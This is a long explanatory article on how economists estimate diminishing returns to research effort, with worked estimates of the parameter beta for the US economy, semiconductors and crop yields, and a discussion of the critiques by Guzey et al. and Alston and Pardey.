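# Field-level estimates of diminishing returns to research effort

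## What does the returns parameter measure?

Economists who study long-run growth treat better technology as something research produces, roughly as a factory produces cars. This raises the question of how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a given pace, and whether that amount rises as the technology matures. The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. It compared research effort with progress in computer chips, farm crops, medicine, listed American companies and the US economy as a whole. In nearly every case, research effort had risen steeply while the rate of progress had stayed level or fallen. The peer-reviewed version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, reached the same conclusion.

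The returns parameter, β, is the percentage by which research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research, falls when the technology gets one percent better. A higher β means steeper diminishing returns, and researchers use it to compare fields.

### The equation

β belongs to an idea production function, an equation giving the growth rate of a technology as a function of research effort and the level already reached. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a version that, with a constant added, looks like this:

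growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology. For chips it might be the number of transistors on a processor, and for corn it might be bushels per acre. For a whole economy it is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. S is the amount of research under way in a given year, and α is a constant that fixes the scale.

λ, the duplication parameter, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by one percent at a given moment. If two laboratories chase the same result, some of their work goes to waste and λ is below one. With λ at 3/4, doubling the researchers raises the pace of progress by about 68 percent and not by 100.

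The last term represents diminishing returns. At β = 0, a researcher adds the same percentage to A whether the field is young or old. At β = 1, doubling A halves research productivity, and at β = 3, it cuts productivity to an eighth. β measures how earlier discoveries affect research productivity, while λ reflects crowding among researchers working at the same time.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress as percentage growth. They define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth, and they call the measured progress "idea output." They admit that this definition is a convenience, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The exception is medicine, where they count years of life saved and give no β because its value would depend on the unit.

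Because β is defined by percentage growth, it can show diminishing returns even when constant research produces the same absolute gain each year. An OECD chapter illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. But percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year, so the same research produced a third less growth once yields were 50 percent higher, which implies a β of one.

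When β is below 1, a fixed research staff adds more units each year than the year before, though not necessarily a higher percentage. When β is above 1, both the number of units added and the percentage fall each year. Some papers model the number of units added and write the exponent as φ = 1 − β, so a negative φ means that past discoveries make the next one harder to reach.

### From spending records to β

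Nobody observes β directly. Bloom and colleagues infer it with an accounting method that needs only data on how fast the technology improved and how much money went into improving it.

Economists first divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, a series called the research deflator. The result is effective research, the number of researchers the money could have hired, which is how research effort is counted in the theory. Economists then divide idea output by effective research to get research productivity, and follow that ratio over the decades. If β were zero, the ratio would stay constant at α. If a field keeps improving at the same rate while its effective research grows tenfold, its research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten.

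Dividing 0.69 by the yearly rate at which research productivity declines gives its half-life, the number of years it takes to fall by half. A decline of 5 percent a year means a half-life of about 14 years.

Getting β takes one more step. With λ at one, research productivity equals α × A^(−β). A quantity of that form shrinks β percent for every percent that A grows, and therefore:

β = rate of decline of research productivity ÷ growth rate of A

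Dividing by the growth rate matters because the rate of decline alone is a poor guide to how hard a field has become. In the 2017 paper, research productivity behind Moore's law (the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years) falls by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the American economy as a whole. But chip density was growing by about 35 percent a year, so β is only 0.2. Research productivity fell quickly because chip density grew so quickly. Bloom and colleagues attribute that rapid growth to demand, since better chips were useful nearly everywhere and research on them therefore grew faster than research elsewhere.

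The same equation yields the condition for holding a steady pace. If the growth rate of A is to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(−β) falls:

growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A ÷ λ

Each time A doubles, the field must multiply its research by 2^(β/λ) to keep improving at the same rate. With λ = 1, this means multiplying research by 1.15 if β = 0.2 and by more than 10 if β = 3.4.

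Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main results for several reasons. Measuring research by spending already gives less weight to weaker recruits, since they earn less. Duplication should also be worst when a field tries to double its staff within a year, and less severe when the staff grows over decades. There is also no agreed value in the literature, and the economist Michael Kremer even considered a value above one because researchers may help each other. In an appendix that sets λ to 3/4, the decline in research productivity for the whole US economy slows from 5.3 to 4.1 percent a year, and its half-life lengthens from 13 to 17 years.

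The choice of λ matters less than it seems to, at least when research expands slowly. With TFP growing at about 1.5 percent a year, those two rates of decline correspond to β values of about 3.5 and 2.7. Dividing each by its own λ gives 3.5 and 3.6. The steady-pace condition depends only on that ratio, so an error in λ largely cancels out. The error doesn't cancel when research jumps all at once, because the immediate gain in speed depends on λ alone.

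### The American economy since the 1930s

For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure idea output as the average growth of TFP in each decade, although not all TFP growth comes from innovation. They measure research input as investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films.

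Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effective research grew 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by a factor of 1.8. Research productivity, the ratio of TFP growth to effective research, therefore fell 41-fold. The decline is 5.1 percent a year in the working paper's text and 5.3 percent in its summary table, which gives a half-life of 13 years. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing as fast as before.

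Dividing 5.1 by TFP growth of about 1.5 percent a year gives a β of 3.4, the value in the working paper's summary table. As a check, growth of 1.5 percent a year over the roughly 73 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods triples A, and three to the power 3.4 is about 41, which matches the measured fall. The steady-pace condition gives a consistent result, though it relies on the same accounting and adds no new evidence. At β = 3.4 the country needed research to grow by 5.1 percent a year, but research grew by only 4.3 percent, and the shortfall compounds to a slowdown of about 1.8 times.

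Bui (2025), in slides on the journal version, makes the same division and also gets 3.4. Jones, in his 2021 review, rounds the aggregate estimate to about 3, which puts φ near −2 and implies that even gains of a fixed size have become harder to achieve. The gap between 3 and 3.4 matters little, because the denominator, TFP growth, is so small that a slight change in it shifts the estimate by that much. If TFP had grown by 1.7 percent a year instead of 1.5, the same decline in research productivity would give a β of 3.0.

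A single β for eight decades also hides variation between periods. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, because TFP growth rose by a larger factor than research effort. It fell eightfold from the 1960s to the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 from the 1980s to the 2000s, about half the long-run yearly rate. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of research effort leaves out research done abroad, from which Americans benefit, though they doubt that any reasonable adjustment would overturn the result. They are probably right about the direction of the trend, since a 23-fold rise in research leaves a lot of room for error, but the exact value of β is more sensitive to such adjustments.

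### Why the whole economy can mislead

The debate behind these estimates predates the 2017 paper. In the growth models that Paul Romer published in 1990 and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, β is zero. A constant number of researchers therefore produces constant exponential growth, and a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Economists call this a scale effect. It made research policy look very powerful, and many later models kept the assumption that β is zero.

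Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, yet economic growth had not accelerated. Population growth explains only part of the increase. Jones (2002) noted that the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of 1 percent.

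Jones's alternative was a modified Romer model, of the type now called semi-endogenous, in which research still drives growth but long-run growth depends on parameters such as the rate of population growth. Rearranged, the steady-pace condition gives the growth rate of A as λ × the growth rate of S ÷ β. Research can grow faster than the population for a while, as more people go to college and more of them become researchers, but not forever. With population growing at 1 percent a year, λ at one and β at 3, technology would eventually improve by only a third of a percent a year. He estimates in the 2021 review that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950, and that most of the rest came from temporary sources such as rising education and research intensity.

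In this kind of model, more research raises the level of technology but does not change the long-run growth rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a review of the idea-based models, observes that population size generally affects either the growth rate or the level of income in all of them. The two sides disagree about which of these it affects.

Several economists answered that the aggregate numbers could not settle the matter. Young (1995) argued this from product variety in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. A larger market supports more kinds of product, and in his example, the average consumer is better off as the number and types of contraceptives increase. But each type then needs its own research to keep improving, so total research can rise with the size of the market while the growth rate stays the same or even falls.

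If a field grows from 1,000 researchers spread evenly over ten products to 10,000 spread evenly over 100, each product still has 100 researchers. If each product also improves as fast as before, anyone comparing total research with total growth would conclude that research productivity had fallen tenfold. But it hasn't changed within each product line, and the true β there is zero. Dinopoulos and Thompson, Peretto, and Howitt built similar models in the late 1990s, which gave other economists a reason to keep assuming constant research productivity.

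Bloom and colleagues answer this reply by considering two cases. If no existing product can be improved and all growth comes from inventing new ones, the aggregate comparison is the right test, and it shows a steep decline in growth relative to research. If growth instead comes from improving existing products, and researchers are spread across ever more of them, the right test is whether the ratio of progress to research holds steady within a single product line. They studied chips, crops, diseases and individual companies to carry out this second test.

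Research productivity could be falling within every product line but constant in the invention of new lines, provided that research on new lines had not grown. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because they know of no model in which a growing population would choose such a split, but they don't rule it out. The cause of the decline is also uncertain. The equation attributes the whole fall in research productivity to the level of A, as if each discovery used up some of the easy ones. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, the four economists compare the decline to drilling for oil in harder rock, and mention that researchers now study for longer and work in larger, more specialized teams. Their paper also allows that companies may have shifted toward defensive research that protects their market position, or that cuts to basic research may have made applied research less productive.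 If either explains much of the decline, the estimate of β still includes its effect, and returns in a field with better institutions might diminish more slowly than the field's history implies.

β matters for artificial intelligence because S measures research work, whether people or machines do it. Until now S has depended on how many people a society could train and pay. Jones's 2021 review treats AI that augments or replaces human researchers as one of the few forces that could keep growth from slowing. If AI systems supplied research labor, S could rise much faster than any population, and β would govern how much the extra labor raised the level of technology. Suppose AI permanently doubled a field's research, on top of its existing growth. Progress would speed up at once, by an amount that depends on λ, then drift back to its old rate as A climbed, leaving technology more advanced than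 it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(λ/β). With λ at one, that is a gain of about 23 percent at the β estimated for the US economy and 32-fold at the β estimated for chips. To hold a field at several times its old speed, research would have to keep growing several times as fast as before. The VoxEU column is skeptical that AI will make ideas easy to find again, because history is usually the safer guide. But these estimates come from a history in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and a sudden jump would be well outside those conditions.

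## How much more research does Moore's law take?

Economy-wide figures cannot show whether research productivity falls within a single product line. Computer chips allow a direct test because one measure, the number of transistors on a processor, tracks their progress over decades, and chipmakers report their research spending.

### Counting transistors and researchers

Bloom and colleagues assume that idea output stayed at exactly 35 percent a year, the pace of Moore's law, from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring it each year. Research productivity therefore has to fall by the same factor that research effort rises, so the result depends entirely on how they measure research effort.

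The assumption is reasonable for those years, since transistor counts follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), a critical essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, disputes much of the study, but one of its figures supports this part. By the essay's calculation, chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. At a steady percentage rate, that means growth of about 32 percent a year, which would leave β at 0.2.

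Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by adding up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide, then dividing by the skilled wage. The list includes Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, but also companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out the faded companies would understate early research and overstate its later growth. The error could be large, since Intel's research in 1971 was only 0.4 percent of the total.

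By this measure, effective research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. The β of 0.2 is based on this decline.

### How much of the spending belongs to Moore's law?

Chip companies also do research unrelated to putting more transistors on a processor. The baseline includes the full research budgets of specialized chip companies. For conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, it includes only a share, which Bloom and colleagues infer from patents.

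A narrower count multiplies every company's research spending by the share of its US patents that fall in the international class for semiconductors, averaged over several years. At Intel this share dropped from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent by 2010, so the narrow count includes less than a tenth of Intel's later research. Two other variants count only half the research spending of conglomerates and of newer companies such as Micron and SK Hynix, which focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars.

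The table gives the working paper's results, with a last column that divides each yearly decline by 35.

| Count of research, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity | Decline per year | Half-life | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 years | 0.19 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 years | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 years | 0.16 |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 years | 0.22 |
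| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 years | 0.39 |

The Intel row is the least informative. Intel was a tiny company in 1971 and one of the largest in the industry by 2014, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects its own growth and is little evidence of how hard chips had become to improve. Halving the conglomerates' weight makes the fall steeper, which can happen only if they did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014. The patent share is a rough guide to spending, because companies patent some kinds of work more readily than others.

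Excluding Intel, β lies between 0.14 and 0.22. Because β is close to zero, small differences within this range have large effects. A permanent doubling of research eventually brings a 32-fold gain at a β of 0.2 but about a 140-fold gain at 0.14.

The estimate also changed while the study was in progress. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling chip density took more than 75 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity was falling by about 10 percent a year. Another draft put the increase at 25-fold, according to the abstract reprinted in a *Must-Read* post by Equitable Growth, an American economic research group. Bloom and colleagues lowered the figure to 18 in the September 2017 working paper and kept it in the journal version. The change from 75 to 18 lowers β only from 0.29 to 0.19, because β depends on the yearly rate of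 decline, and a difference in that rate compounds over 43 years into a much larger difference in the total.

In the 2020 version, Bloom and colleagues also measure output by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in the semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011. On this measure, research productivity falls 5-fold with the narrow count of research and 11-fold with the broad one, or 7-fold and 13-fold when research by equipment makers is included. Industry TFP has an advantage over the transistor count because it covers all the chips that the companies sell, not only processors. Some research that looks wasted when output is measured in transistors may therefore show up as progress.

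The yearly declines on this measure run from 3.2 to 6.1 percent. The technology level is now the industry's TFP, so calculating β means dividing these declines by TFP's growth rate, not by 35. If semiconductor TFP had grown by 20 percent a year, for example, β would be between 0.16 and 0.31.

### Why the fastest field has the lowest β

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the American economy, although β is far lower for chips, and counting in doublings shows why.

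Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling cut research productivity by only about 13 percent, but together they reduced it 18-fold. The American economy's TFP has tripled since the 1930s, which is little more than one and a half doublings, and each doubling cut research productivity by more than 90 percent.

How fast chips went through those doublings depended on the amount of research. Effective research on chips grew by 6.8 percent a year for four decades, compared with 4.3 percent in the whole economy. Because β for chips is low, each increase in research produced a lot of further progress. At the economy's β of 3.4, the same growth in research would sustain improvement of only 2 percent a year.

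Some of the gap between 0.2 and 3.4 also comes from the choice of measure. Transistor counts grow quickly, and a measure of chip progress that grew half as fast on the same research would have twice the β. Bloom and colleagues mention computing per watt and the cost of information technology as alternatives, but chose transistors because Moore's law originally referred to them.

### Could the whole decline disappear?

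Guzey and colleagues argue that the 18-fold estimate leaves out so much that four plausible adjustments could reverse it. The first three adjustments reduce the required increase in researchers from 18-fold to 8-fold, then to 4-fold, then to no increase. The fourth halves the number of researchers required, which would mean that ideas for chips had become twice as easy to find. They call this a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. They claim that the estimate is fragile, so the quality of each adjustment matters.

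The cut from 18 to 8 removes research outside semiconductors. It has the best support because Bloom and colleagues made it themselves, and the result is the narrow count in the table above.

Guzey and colleagues cut the figure from 8 to 4 by supposing that the number of applications for semiconductors doubled and that only half of semiconductor research still serves Moore's law. They suppose this because semiconductors now go into solar cells, sensors and many other products. They print a letter from an employee of two of the chip companies in the study, who describes how much of the industry's work goes into image sensors, amplifiers, radio chips and power supplies. These products often need their own manufacturing processes, many of which do not increase transistor density.

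They also found that Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips and pay other companies to make them, account for 102,000 researchers in the 2014 data. That figure comes from dividing roughly $9 billion of research spending by a wage of about $90,000, not from a headcount.

The letter gives good reason to doubt that the baseline measures only Moore's law research. But the 102,000 researchers come from the broad count, and the narrow count may already have removed many of them, so using them to justify a further halving could subtract the same people twice. The letter also lists some makers of graphics processors, of which Nvidia is the best known, among the companies that do increase density.

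The halving has a further problem. Only a change in the share of research aimed at density can affect the estimate, and that share was already below 100 percent in 1971. The essay itself quotes a history of Silicon Valley about Bob Widlar, an engineer whose analog circuits at one point held about three quarters of the world market. He worked at National Semiconductor, one of the companies in the early data, and analog circuits were not part of the race to fit more transistors on a processor.

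*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article on this literature in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, calculates that for research to have stayed as productive as it was in 1970, the share devoted to packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100 percent to about 5 percent. The article treats this as too large a change to believe. That is probably right for the industry, though the semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell by a similar amount, from 75 percent to 8 percent. The narrow count allows for that shift and still shows an 8-fold fall in research productivity.

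The next adjustment, from 4 to 1, assumes that talented people left chips for software. Guzey and colleagues suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, and that this cut ideas per person fourfold. They have no data on the ability of chip researchers. The fourfold figure comes from a study of mathematically gifted young Americans, in which people in the top quarter of a percent were about six times as likely to earn a patent as people in the bottom quarter of the top 1 percent. Guzey and colleagues treat this as a sixfold drop in ideas over 0.75 percentile points and interpolate linearly, so a fall of 0.5 points, two thirds of the distance, becomes a fourfold drop.

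The arithmetic is wrong. Two thirds of the way along a straight line from 6 to 1 is 2.7, and a fall from 6 to 2.7 is a factor of about 2.25. Even a constant percentage drop per step gives a factor of only 3.3. Using 2.25 instead of 4 brings the chain to 1.8 at this point, which means that chips still need almost twice as many researchers as in 1971. The last adjustment then lowers it to 0.9, so ideas would have become only slightly easier to find. Whether someone has a patent is also a poor guide to how many ideas they contribute. The wage deflator is already supposed to correct for talent, though Guzey and colleagues doubt that it does.

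The adjustment from 1 to 0.5 assumes that the companies in the sample became older and more bureaucratic, so that they need twice as many researchers to get an idea into production. Guzey and colleagues offer no measurement of this effect. The adjustment also changes the question, because a company that needs twice as many people has become less productive at research even if bureaucracy is the cause. The adjustment would matter to someone who wanted to know how quickly the ideas themselves were running out, or how well a newly organized research effort might do.

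All four adjustments push in the same direction, and the exercise leaves out an influence that pushes the other way. Guzey and colleagues point out elsewhere in the essay that a modern chip factory could not exist without computers, so progress in chips helps produce more progress in chips. Bloom and colleagues count such help from outside the measured research as raising research productivity, which would presumably have declined more steeply without it.

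The original authors replied on September 8, 2021, before the essay came out. They asked whether anyone really believed that the number of researchers working on Moore's law worldwide, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 as in 2005, as their critics would have to for the finding to be wrong. They did not go through the four adjustments, but they repeated that their evidence concerns how hard it is to sustain exponential growth.

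Guzey and colleagues do not believe that the number stayed constant either, so the two sides agree on the direction of the change and disagree about its size. Some evidence from the chip industry supports two of the adjustments. Accepting both in full leaves a 4-fold fall, or 3.2 percent a year, and a β of about 0.09. This β is half the usual estimate, but the evidence for the second adjustment is weak, and a β between 0.14 and 0.22 fits the data better.

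### Chips since 2014

The research data stop in 2014, when people in the industry were already arguing about whether Moore's law was slowing. Bloom and colleagues noted in 2017 that "there always seems to be such discussion" and that chipmakers had recently shifted their focus from speed to saving energy. They added that a slowdown would strengthen their result, because more research would be producing less progress.

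Nvidia's largest data-center processors give a rough idea of the pace since then. The V100 of 2017 had about 21 billion transistors and the B200 of 2024 had 208 billion, which is growth of about 33 percent a year, nearly the old rate. But the B200 joins two pieces of silicon in one package, each close to the largest size that a factory can print. The count per piece rose from 21 billion to 104 billion, or about 23 percent a year, which is a doubling every three years instead of every two. These figures come from a single company and don't measure cost per transistor, but they suggest that the steady 35 percent now depends on putting more silicon into each product.

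Slower growth in transistor counts raises β by an amount that depends on the period measured. If transistor counts grew 23 percent a year for ten years after 2014 while effective research kept growing at its earlier 6.8 percent, research would double and the rate of progress would fall by a third. Research productivity would then drop about 3-fold while the number of transistors rose 10-fold, implying a β of almost 0.5 for the decade. The average β since 1971 would rise only to 0.23, because transistor counts had already doubled more than 21 times before the slowdown.

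## How much more research does it take to raise crop yields?

Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while chip density doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues apply the same accounting to these four crops. Seed research on corn and soybeans grew even faster than research on chips, but yields grew far more slowly than chip density, so most of the β values for crops are many times higher than the one for chips.

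### Measuring yields and research

Bloom and colleagues start from the US Department of Agriculture's national yields, in bushels or pounds per planted acre. Weather and pests make these yields fluctuate, and bad years cut them by more than good years raise them, so the paper smooths each series with a statistical filter that keeps the trend. It measures idea output as the average growth rate of the smoothed yield over the next five years. For example, it compares research in 1990 with yield growth from 1990 to 1995.

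To measure research effort, they add up public and private research spending on each crop and divide by the wage of skilled workers. They leave out research on machinery, farm management and handling after the harvest, and count the rest in two ways. The narrow count covers only research on seeds, including cross-breeding and genetic modification, such as changes that help a plant resist insects or survive weedkiller. The broad count adds research on crop protection, including new herbicides and pesticides.

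The table gives the working paper's results for 1969 to 2009. The β values are based on average yield growth of about 1.4 percent a year for corn and cotton, 1.2 percent for soybeans and 0.9 percent for wheat.

| Crop | Count of research | Rise in effective research | Change in research productivity | Change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Narrow | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | −9.9% | 7.2 |
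| Corn | Broad | 5.3-fold | 12-fold fall | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | Narrow | 23-fold | 19-fold fall | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Soybeans | Broad | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold fall | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton | Narrow | 11-fold | 3.8-fold fall | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton | Broad | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat | Narrow | 6.1-fold | 12-fold fall | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat | Broad | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold fall | −3.3% | 3.7 |

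Corn yield growth slowed by a factor of about 2.3 while research increased, so research productivity fell by more than research rose. At a β of 4.5, keeping corn yields growing at 1.4 percent a year would require research to grow by about 6 percent a year, doubling every 11 years. On the broad count, research grew by 4.2 percent a year.

For cotton, by contrast, yield growth was almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, while broadly counted research rose only 1.7-fold. Measured research productivity therefore rose by 1.3 percent a year, and β is negative, which would mean that each advance made the next one easier. This is only weak evidence that cotton escaped diminishing returns, because the calculation compares growth rates at the two ends of a 40-year period, and a slump at the start or a boom at the end can change the sign. The estimates for the other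 crops have the same weakness, but research on corn and soybeans rose so much that no plausible change in the endpoints would reverse the result.

### Why corn has two values of β

Both counts use the same yields, so the whole gap between 7.2 and 4.5 comes from the difference in research growth. Research on corn seeds grew by 7.8 percent a year, and research on seeds and protection together grew by 4.2 percent. Seed research rose 23-fold because it started small. The total rose 5.3-fold, so if protection research at least held steady, seed research was at most about a fifth of the total in 1969.

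Because yields grow slowly, the crop estimates of β are much more sensitive than the chip estimate to decisions about which research to include. Corn's β is research growth divided by yield growth of 1.4 percent a year, so each extra percentage point in the yearly growth of research adds about 0.7. The same extra point adds only 0.03 to the β for chips, because chip density grew by 35 percent a year.

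The broad count is probably the better match for yields on real farms, which depend on weeds and insects as well as seeds. The narrow count is also biased because it includes some relocated work as new effort. When companies began to breed insect resistance into plants, some work that might once have gone into insecticides went into seeds. But the broad count combines research that raises yields with some protection research that only keeps them from falling.

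### Land, weather and labor

Average yields could also understate the gains from better seeds if farmers had expanded onto poorer land, which would pull the average down. Bloom and colleagues reply that the acreage of some crops has shrunk, and that land quality would have to decline at an implausibly fast, exponential rate to explain their results. They also find the same pattern in data for individual states. Wheat supports their argument, since American farmers planted 88 million acres of it in 1981 and fewer than 46 million in 2019. If farmers gave up their worst fields first, the average wheat field improved, and measured yields overstate the gains from research.

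The smoothing evens out droughts and other bad seasons, but not a slow change in climate, which would hold yields down year after year and make research look less productive than it was.

Another objection is that yield per acre misses much of the gains in farming. A bigger tractor lets one person work more land without raising yield per acre, so output per farm worker can grow much faster than yield. Bloom and colleagues chose yield per acre because it is more closely linked to the seed and chemical research they can count, whereas output per worker depends heavily on tractors and satellite navigation. That choice makes sense for measuring how hard it has become to improve a crop, but the resulting β does not describe farming as a whole.

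Total factor productivity (TFP) is a broader measure than crop yield because, as Clancy explains in *Is Technological Progress Slowing?*, it covers everything farms produce and use, not just bushels and acres. Bloom and colleagues added TFP estimates for agriculture in the 2020 version of their study. Between 1970 and 2007, effective research on US agriculture doubled and research productivity fell almost 4-fold, or 3.7 percent a year, which gives a β of 2.2. When they count research worldwide, from 1980 to 2010, the decline is 5.5 percent a year and β is 3.3. Both β values are lower than those for corn, and 2.2 is also below the β for the American economy.

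### Research that pays off decades later

Agricultural economists had been estimating the effects of research for decades before this study, and they use a different model. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, accept that research has grown much faster than productivity. They estimate that TFP growth per unit of research in the whole American economy fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the 41-fold fall in the working paper. But they argue that this doesn't prove researchers have become less productive, because productivity in any year depends on research from many earlier years.

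In their tradition, TFP depends on a knowledge stock, K, which is a weighted sum of past research spending, R:

TFP = constant × K^e

K this year = w₀ × R this year + w₁ × R last year + w₂ × R two years ago + …

The exponent e is the percentage by which TFP rises when the knowledge stock rises by one percent. The weights, w, are how much research of each age still contributes. They start near zero because a new wheat variety takes years to breed and farmers take more years to adopt it. They then rise to a peak and fall as pests adapt to the variety and better ones replace it. Two shapes are standard for US agriculture, one lasting 35 years and the other 50.

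In this model, a constant research budget eventually produces no productivity growth, because new research then only replaces knowledge that has become obsolete. Productivity grows only while research grows, even if researchers are as good at their work as ever.

The two traditions can interpret the same growth differently. Suppose research has long grown by 4 percent a year and e is 0.5. The knowledge stock then also grows by 4 percent a year, and TFP grows by 2 percent. Alston and Pardey would call research productivity constant because the weights never change. Bloom and colleagues would divide the steady 2 percent by a growing research effort, find research productivity falling by 4 percent a year, and calculate a β of 2. This calculation gives 1/e whenever research grows steadily.

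That lets us compare estimates from the two sides. In *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines* (2024), Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues estimate that e is about 0.5 for public research on US farms, and cite about 0.3 as typical of other studies of public research. Those values correspond to β of 2 and 3.3, close to the 2.2 and 3.3 in the 2020 version of the Bloom study. The match is partly luck, since one side counts only public spending and the other includes spending by companies. But it suggests that the two traditions broadly agree on how fast research must grow to keep farm productivity rising. They differ over whether to describe this as ideas becoming harder to find.

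If research effort stays constant, productivity growth slows but never stops in the model with a positive β. In the knowledge-stock model, growth does stop, and if research falls, productivity eventually falls too.

### What a long lag does to the estimates

If research grows at a steady rate, ignoring the lag does not change the estimate of β. Research 30 years ago is then a fixed fraction of research today, so dividing by today's research instead changes the level of research productivity but not its rate of decline.

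The delay between research and its results distorts estimates of returns when research changes pace. Suppose a field doubles its research in 1990 and the results take 30 years to arrive. Growth hardly changes until 2020, so growth per current researcher halves, and an economist using data from 1980 to 2010 would find steep diminishing returns where there were none. If the field had instead stopped expanding its research in 1990, earlier work would have kept growth going, and research would have looked more productive than it was.

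The second case resembles public farm research in the United States. Spending rose steadily for most of the twentieth century, grew more slowly after 1970, stagnated around 2000 and then fell. With a 30-year lag, productivity growth between 1969 and 2009 came largely from research done between 1939 and 1979, when public budgets grew faster than they did later. Correcting for the lag would therefore tend to increase the measured decline for public research. In wheat breeding, for example, Alston and Pardey estimate that yearly spending, adjusted for inflation, rose from less than $100 million in the early 1970s to around $135 million in the late 2010s, while the corresponding knowledge stock rose nearly five-fold, from about $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017.

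A lag also lowers the financial return on research. A dollar of research that produces ten dollars of extra farm output earns 58 percent a year if the output comes after five years, and 8 percent a year if it comes after 30.

In practice, the assumed lag does not change estimated returns that much, because changing the lag in a statistical model also changes the estimated benefit. Alston and Pardey report work by Wang and co-authors, who fitted several lag shapes to data on US public farm research. Most gave surprisingly similar values of e and rates of return, despite very different assumed lags. The exception was a version with immediate and permanent effects, in which more research was associated with lower productivity. Alston and Pardey take this as a rejection of the timing that Bloom and colleagues assume. The result does count against that timing, but the similarity of the other results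 means that the data alone cannot determine how long the lag is. The case for a lag of decades rests mainly on histories of particular technologies, from the first experiments to adoption by farmers.

### Are wheat breeders producing less?

Alston and Pardey also measure research productivity in wheat by the number of new varieties instead of by yields. Farmers in the United States planted 33 named varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About four new varieties a year entered use in the first decade of the data, 20 to 30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has fluctuated around 200 since 1970, so the number of new varieties per scientist has risen greatly.

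Alston and Pardey prefer to measure output against the knowledge stock, which gives more mixed results. New varieties per dollar of the stock fell until the early 1990s, were flat until about 2000 and then rose. Applications for plant variety protection, a form of limited patent, followed a similar pattern but without the early decline.

These numbers show that breeders have not run out of new varieties. They are much weaker evidence about yields, which rose in a roughly straight line over the century, at an average of about 1 percent a year. The flow of new varieties has more than doubled since 2004, while percentage yield growth has slowed over the long run. Each new variety therefore now seems to add less to the national yield than it once did, which Bloom and colleagues would call diminishing returns.

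Alston and Pardey's partial answer is that a new variety can be valuable without raising the average yield. Some varieties replace older ones that no longer resist a disease, and others suit a particular soil or climate. The average variety in American fields was 36 years old in 1919 and 9 in 2019. If pests and diseases now wear varieties out faster, breeders must do more work just to keep yields where they are, and yield growth alone understates what they accomplish. But that maintenance is part of the research it takes to raise yields, so it belongs in β.

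Their other evidence is a review of 492 studies with 3,426 estimates of the return on agricultural research, which found recent returns "as high as ever." This is compatible with a high β, because research can remain an excellent investment even if each percentage point of growth takes more of it. A one percent improvement now applies to much more output than it once did, since US farm output nearly tripled between 1949 and 2017, according to Clancy.

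Some of the dispute is over the word "ideas." Alston and Pardey write that they would have objected much less to the study if it had used its own alternative title, which refers to exponential growth, and had limited its claims to that. Whether straight-line growth in yields should count as a slowdown is a separate question about units.

### The cost of a warmer climate

Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues use the knowledge-stock model to estimate how much public research American farming needs just to offset climate change. They published the peer-reviewed version of their 2024 preprint in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2025.

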